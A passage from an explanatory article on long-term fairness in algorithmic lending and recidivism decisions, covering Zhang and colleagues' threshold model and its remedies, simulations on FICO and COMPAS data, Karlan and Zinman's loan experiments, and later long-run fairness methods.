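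Borrowers in the one-step model gain by repaying and lose by defaulting, so the model looks more like mixed case (D), in which acceptance helps the qualified and harms the unqualified. This comparison appears in neither paper, and it is only approximate, since a change in a credit score is not a change in qualification. But the same calculation applies to both. If acceptance harms an unqualified person twice as much as it helps a qualified one, an extra acceptance raises the group's next qualification rate only when the applicant has more than a 67% chance of being qualified, the same cut-off as in the one-step experiment.

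On this reading, the 2020 theorems do not cover the kind of lending that worried Lydia T. Liu and her colleagues. The proofs require that lowering the threshold always moves a group's equilibrium in the same direction. In the mixed cases, lowering the threshold can raise the equilibrium at first and then reduce it as the threshold falls further, and Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot compare the rules in general in these cases.

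This comparison depends partly on how rejection affects applicants. Lydia T. Liu and colleagues note that a denied credit inquiry may lower a score, though by much less than a default, and they show how to add this drop to their model. If rejection lowered scores more than default did, lending would be better than rejection for every applicant, and the model would resemble a leg-up case.

### Why two earlier papers favoured demographic parity

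Two papers from around the same time reached more encouraging conclusions about demographic parity. Both assume the two groups respond to decisions in the same way.

In the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, the institution knows exactly who is qualified and, without a fairness rule, accepts only those people. Under demographic parity, it can either turn away some qualified people from the stronger group (under-acceptance) or accept some unqualified people from the weaker one (over-acceptance). Its choice depends on the groups' sizes and on how much it gains or loses from each person it accepts. For example, if it loses four times as much on an unqualified person as it gains from a qualified one, it over-accepts only when the stronger group makes up at least 80% of the population.

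Under-acceptance reliably makes the groups equally qualified, even when they would otherwise remain at different levels. The proof assumes that a qualified person is at least as likely as an unqualified person to be qualified in the next round. The institution treats the weaker group as it would with no rule, so that group follows its usual path. The stronger group now has the same acceptance rate, responds in the same way and moves towards the weaker group's level. The population ends up no more qualified than before, and possibly less so.

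With over-acceptance, by contrast, the stronger group follows its usual path, and the extra acceptances may bring the weaker group up to the same level. If they do, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. But Mouzannar and colleagues cannot guarantee that result, and over-acceptance can even keep the groups unequal when they would have become equal without it.

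The benefit here comes from moving a group from a poor equilibrium to a better or more equal one. Theorems 3 to 5 assume a single equilibrium, which rules this out. Under that assumption, two groups with the same scores and the same responses in the 2020 model would reach the same qualification rate without help, leaving no gap for demographic parity to close.

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, make an even stronger case for the rule. In their model, an institution gives a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores, who are also the ones who will succeed. Each round, a group's average score falls by a constant fraction and rises in proportion to the group's acceptance rate. Any initial advantage therefore grows, because the leading group wins more places, which raises its scores and wins it even more places. Equal opportunity cannot stop this, because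 the institution already accepts everyone in each group who will succeed.

Their example has 100 people in the protected group, 200 others and 50 places. Without a fairness rule, if the protected group starts slightly behind, its average score falls to zero while the others' settles at 2.5. Demographic parity gives both groups one place for every six people, and both averages settle at about 1.67. The average over all 300 people is about 1.67 with or without the rule, because the number of places fixes the total gain.

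Paaßen and colleagues say their model is meant to show that vicious cycles can occur, not to describe every setting realistically. Their result depends on acceptance always helping a group, and on equal acceptance rates helping both groups equally. If one group gained less from each acceptance, equal acceptance rates would leave it permanently behind, as they do in the leg-up case of Theorem 4.

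## Remedies and simulations on credit and recidivism data

Because a fairness rule can widen the gap between two groups, Zhang and colleagues propose three other ways to improve the long-run outcome. The institution can give up some immediate gain or set a separate threshold for each group based on the long-run effect, or someone can help people become and stay qualified. The results for all three assume that each policy has a single equilibrium.

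### Giving up some immediate gain

Under Proposition 1, the institution still follows the fairness rule in every round, since even a short breach may lead to a costly lawsuit, but it no longer picks the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the rule. Lower thresholds for both groups improve both long-run qualification rates when the leg-up effect dominates, and higher thresholds improve them when lack of motivation dominates.

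The institution may even gain more in the long run. In the two-round example, equal opportunity eventually produces a common threshold of −0.34, with 72.7% of group a and 34.1% of group b qualified. If each qualified person accepted counts as +1 and each unqualified one as −1, the institution gains 37.6 per 100 applicants in every round. If it then lowers the threshold to −4 and keeps it there, its gain first drops to 31.9, but more people become qualified, and the gain rises to 39.5 in the next round. By the model's equations, the qualified shares of the two groups settle at 79.4% and 46.6%, and the institution's gain settles at 45.2.

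Lowering the threshold slightly barely reduces the institution's immediate return, because borderline applicants break even on average. Each extra acceptance also raises the next round's qualification rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small enough cut leaves the institution better off in one special case, where equal opportunity applies, the leg-up effect dominates and both groups have the same feature distributions. They do not show how large a cut can be in general before it leaves the institution worse off.

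### Aiming the thresholds at equal rates

An institution that need not satisfy a fairness rule in every round can choose each group's threshold separately. A threshold can move a group's long-run rate only so far, however. In a leg-up case, the rate is lowest if the institution rejects everybody and highest if it accepts everybody. Two groups can end up equal only if their ranges overlap. Proposition 2 gives the range for each group as

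[ (1 − max(T₁₁, T₁₀)) / max(T₀₁, T₀₀), (1 − min(T₁₁, T₁₀)) / min(T₀₁, T₀₀) ].

These are limits on 1/α − 1, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people, although they are printed in the proposition as limits on α. In the two-round example, the ratio can lie between 0.2 and 1.25 for group a, which means a qualification rate between 44.4% and 83.3%. For group b, it can lie between 0.6 and 5, or a rate between 16.7% and 62.5%. The institution can therefore equalize the groups' qualification rates only at a value between about 44% and 62.5%.

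A fixed threshold for each group is enough to reach the target. For example, if the institution accepts everyone in group b, the gap between b's rate and 62.5% shrinks to a fifth each round. The proof also allows thresholds that fall as a group's rate rises, but in a leg-up case these can lead the group to a different equilibrium.

The table compares the two ends of the range with two other policies, again using the model's equations.

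| Policy | Accepted (a / b) | Qualified in the long run (a / b) | Gain per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 82% / 22% | 78.4% / 25.5% | 40 |
| Equal rates, low end | 0% / 63% | 44.4% / 44.4% | 11 |
| Equal rates, high end | 42% / 100% | 62.5% / 62.5% | 32 |
| Accept everybody | 100% / 100% | 83.3% / 62.5% | 46 |

At the low end, the institution accepts nobody from group a, and the share of qualified people across both groups falls from 52% to 44%. At the high end, group b reaches its highest possible qualification rate, but it would also reach that rate if the institution accepted everybody. The equality comes entirely from holding group a 21 points below the rate it could reach.

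A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues made this objection in general terms, pointing out that Proposition 2 ignores what is lost to achieve equality, and that making everybody worse off can often achieve it. The proposition does allow this. If two groups would settle at 70% and 50% without any rule, thresholds that bring both down to 30% would satisfy it, provided that 30% lies within both ranges.

Sometimes no thresholds can equalize the groups' long-run qualification rates. If accepted members of group b had a 0.3 chance of being qualified in the next round when unqualified now and a 0.5 chance when qualified now, instead of 0.5 and 0.7, the group's long-run rate could never exceed 37.5%. Group a's can never fall below 44.4%.

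### Supporting people directly

The third remedy changes the transition probabilities, for instance by training borrowers or helping rejected applicants. Proposition 3 shows that raising any of a group's four probabilities raises that group's long-run qualification rate.

If a support programme in the two-round example doubles the chance that an unqualified, rejected member of group b becomes qualified, from 10% to 20%, b's long-run qualification rate rises from 25.5% to about 41% with no fairness rule. Demographic parity raises b's rate by the same amount but lowers group a's from 78.4% to 68.0%, while the programme leaves a's rate unchanged.

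Under a fairness rule, support for one group can affect the other. If more of group a becomes qualified, the institution lowers both thresholds. When lack of motivation dominates, this reduces group b's qualification rate. A programme that reaches only the stronger group therefore widens the gap by raising that group's rate and lowering the other's.

One reviewer complained that Proposition 3 depends on changing something nobody controls. Another said the help would be hard to target in practice, because a lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. A programme open to everyone who was rejected would avoid that problem but cost more. The proposition does not cover what support costs or which kinds work.

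### The credit simulation

Zhang and colleagues then ran the model on the FICO data, with a Black group that was 12% of the population and a white group that was 88%. They took the starting repayment rates from the data, 0.34 for the Black group and 0.76 for the white group. They fitted smooth curves to the scores of people who would and would not repay in each group, computed the thresholds for each policy and updated the repayment rates round by round.

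The responses to decisions did not come from the data. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the leg-up effect dominates and tried a grid of values:

| Setting | T₀₀ | T₁₁ | Values tried for T₀₁ and T₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same responses, both groups | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Different responses, Black group | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.53, 0.69, 0.85 |
| Different responses, white group | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |

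These choices matter more than the starting rates. If a setting has only one equilibrium, the initial gap of 42 points affects how the rates change over time but not where they settle. At one corner of the first grid, where T₀₁ is 0.1 and T₁₀ is 0.9, acceptance makes no difference to anyone, and both groups end at 50% under every policy.

When both groups responded in the same way, the Black group's repayment rate stayed lower, but demographic parity generally brought the two rates close to equality. Equal opportunity was less reliable, bringing the rates close to equality when rejected people who could repay were likely to remain able to (a high T₁₀). When T₁₀ was low, it made the inequality worse as T₀₁ rose. Giving the white group better chances after rejection widened the gap further.

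The poor results for equal opportunity do not contradict Theorem 5, under which this rule narrows the gap. The theorem requires qualified people to score alike in both groups (Condition 2), and the fitted credit scores may not meet this condition. If a bank with no rule already accepts a larger share of the qualified people in the weaker group, equal opportunity makes the bank stricter towards that group. In a leg-up case, that lowers the group's repayment rate. The theorem's demanding condition on the bank's gains and losses may also fail.

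Zhang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with research on group lending, which found that training and good leadership improve repayment. Their simulation represents such help as an increase in T₀₁, which raises repayment rates. Proposition 3 guarantees this rise, so the agreement with that research does not test the model.

### The recidivism simulation

The second simulation uses data on 5,278 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In this simulation, a "qualified" person is one who reoffends and "acceptance" means incarceration, so a high qualification rate is bad. The starting qualification rates were 52.3% for the Black group and 39.1% for the white group. The simulated court has no fairness rule and incarcerates everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, normally 50%.

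An early version of the paper assumed that incarceration makes people less likely to reoffend, which corresponds to condition (A). Two reviewers objected, citing studies that suggested the opposite. One added that courts use COMPAS to decide on pretrial detention, which may itself increase reoffending, and considered the data set unsuitable for this experiment. The final paper therefore reports all four conditions, although its appendix still says that recidivism would satisfy (A).

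The researchers tried 125 sets of transition probabilities and compared the usual cutoff with a higher one (80%) and a lower one (20%). The middle columns below cover only the settings that reached a stable rate.

| Effect of incarceration on reoffending | Higher cutoff reduced it | Lower cutoff reduced it | Rates oscillated (usual / higher / lower cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Lowers it for everyone | 0% | 100% | 29% / 12% / 36% |
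| (B) Raises it for everyone | 99% | 1% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| (C) Raises it for non-reoffenders, lowers it for reoffenders | 37% | 28% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| (D) Lowers it for non-reoffenders, raises it for reoffenders | 79% | 63% | 6% / 0% / 13% |

In the simulation, the better policy is to lock up more people if prison is assumed to prevent crime, and fewer if it is assumed to cause crime. Under (A), one setting had a long-run reoffending rate of 30.6% at the usual cutoff, 34.2% at the higher one and 15.6% at the lower one. These figures result from the probabilities chosen for the simulation and are not data from any court.

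Oscillation under (A) works the same way as in the earlier example, where rates swing between 10% and 90%. Oscillation happened mostly when incarceration cut the chance of reoffending by more than half.

Both data sets are single snapshots, and the simulations use only invented responses to decisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure.

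### What happens to people who get a loan

A field experiment can measure part of what the simulations assume. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income. The lender usually rejected half of its new applicants. During the experiment, loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into hopeless and borderline cases, and a computer randomly selected some of the borderline ones for approval. The officers approved 53% of those selected.

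Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had picked had higher incomes, were more likely to have kept their jobs and were less likely to go hungry. They also reported more stress and depression. After 15 to 27 months, they were more likely to have a credit score, but their scores were no higher or lower. Since only about half of those picked got a loan, the effect on borrowers is roughly twice the measured difference between the groups.

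These are the right people to study because a fairness rule mainly changes the outcome for borderline applicants. The better jobs and incomes suggest a leg-up effect. The unchanged credit score, which is closer to qualification in the 2020 model, suggests little effect in either direction. The score comparison is imperfect because the loans also gave scores to people who would otherwise have had none. Karlan and Zinman ruled out a large negative effect on scores, which counts against the fear that such loans trap borrowers in debt.

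The experiment does not provide the model's four transition probabilities. It gives one average for borderline applicants and does not separate those who would have repaid from those who would not. It also does not follow people through repeated decisions. The benefits may not extend to other kinds of loan. Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a lender in Manila that randomly gave credit to borderline small-business owners. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, they found no support for the usual claim that such credit increases profits, business size and household consumption.

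### Methods that aim at the long run

Later researchers have tried to build long-run goals into the decision policy. Most use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out decisions and gradually favours those that lead to better total results over many rounds.

Mingyan Liu and Yang Liu, who both worked on the 2020 study, took this approach with Tongxin Yin and Reilly Raab in *Long-term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023). Their method works without advance knowledge of how people respond. According to Gohar and colleagues, it adapts an "upper confidence bound" algorithm, which rates uncertain options optimistically so that it keeps learning about them. The method accepts short-term sacrifices, and the four researchers derived high-probability limits on its total loss and total fairness violations. It assumes that the institution eventually sees everyone's true outcome, an assumption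 that Valdrighi and colleagues criticise in earlier long-term methods generally.

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, first estimate how decisions change people's scores, then choose the end state they want, and finally compute one fixed policy that leads there from any starting point. This resembles Proposition 2, but the designer can also include profit or a fairness rule in the target. The policy's guarantee of reaching the target relies on a standard theorem about Markov chains. If people can eventually move from any score to any other and do not move through the scores in a fixed cycle, the score distribution settles at the same long-run state wherever it starts.

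They tested the method on FICO scores grouped into four bands, with assumed borrower responses. A policy that maximised profit subject to near-equal opportunity reached the same end state from ten random starting distributions. In the long run, it was about as fair as a policy retrained every round to be fair, and it earned almost as much as a policy that ignored fairness. The retrained policy had achieved fairness by lending to everyone. A policy designed to maximise repayment ability without losing money was the fairer of two long-term policies for about 40 rounds, but then became highly unfair by the equal opportunity standard.

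Rateike and colleagues assume that the responses stay constant and are either known or can be estimated from good data. They acknowledge that few suitable data sets follow people over time. If the calculation shows that no fixed policy can maintain the desired state, the designer has to change the target or the conditions people face.

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) seek a policy that makes the total expected gain in qualification the same in both groups. Equal gains leave any initial gap in place. If one group starts at 60 points and the other at 30, and both gain 10, the gap remains 30. Lear and Zhang therefore add a version that accounts for the initial difference.

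In three simulated loan markets, their methods produced smaller differences in gain than three alternatives, one of which only maximised profit. The method does not require the response probabilities in advance, but it needs a simulator for training and a visible measure of qualification, here a credit score. The designer must also decide how much weight to give each improvement. In these experiments, moving from advanced to expert counted for more than moving from beginner to intermediate.

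In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for targeting outcomes. They simulated a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men richer at the start. A repaid loan makes the borrower richer, and both wealth and past approvals encourage a group to apply again. The lender uses a learning algorithm that accounts for these effects.

| What the lender was trained to do | Wealth gap, based on outcomes | Wealth gap, based on equal opportunity |
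|---|---|---|
| Reduce the difference between the groups | 46.5 | 1,087 |
| Raise the worse-off group | 3,082 | 208 |
| Raise the total for both groups | 1,956 | 535 |

A lender interested only in profit left a wealth gap of 1,181. Penalising the difference in wealth almost eliminated the gap, and the lender still earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity, which penalises the difference in approval rates among creditworthy applicants, barely reduced the gap because the lender soon satisfied that rule while men went on to file four times as many applications. Under the other two objectives, equal opportunity produced the smaller gap, but its results varied greatly between runs. Palit and colleagues still prefer outcome-based goals because 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan under equal opportunity, while nearly everyone received one under the outcome-based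 policies.

The lender in this simulation does not know any applicant's risk of default and sees repayment only on the loans it makes. It must, however, know the average wealth of both groups and have a usable model of how approvals affect applications. The simulation also assumes that default never makes a borrower poorer, which removes the central harm in Lydia T. Liu and colleagues' one-step model. Each person's risk of default stays fixed, so loans can make people richer but cannot change how likely they are to repay.
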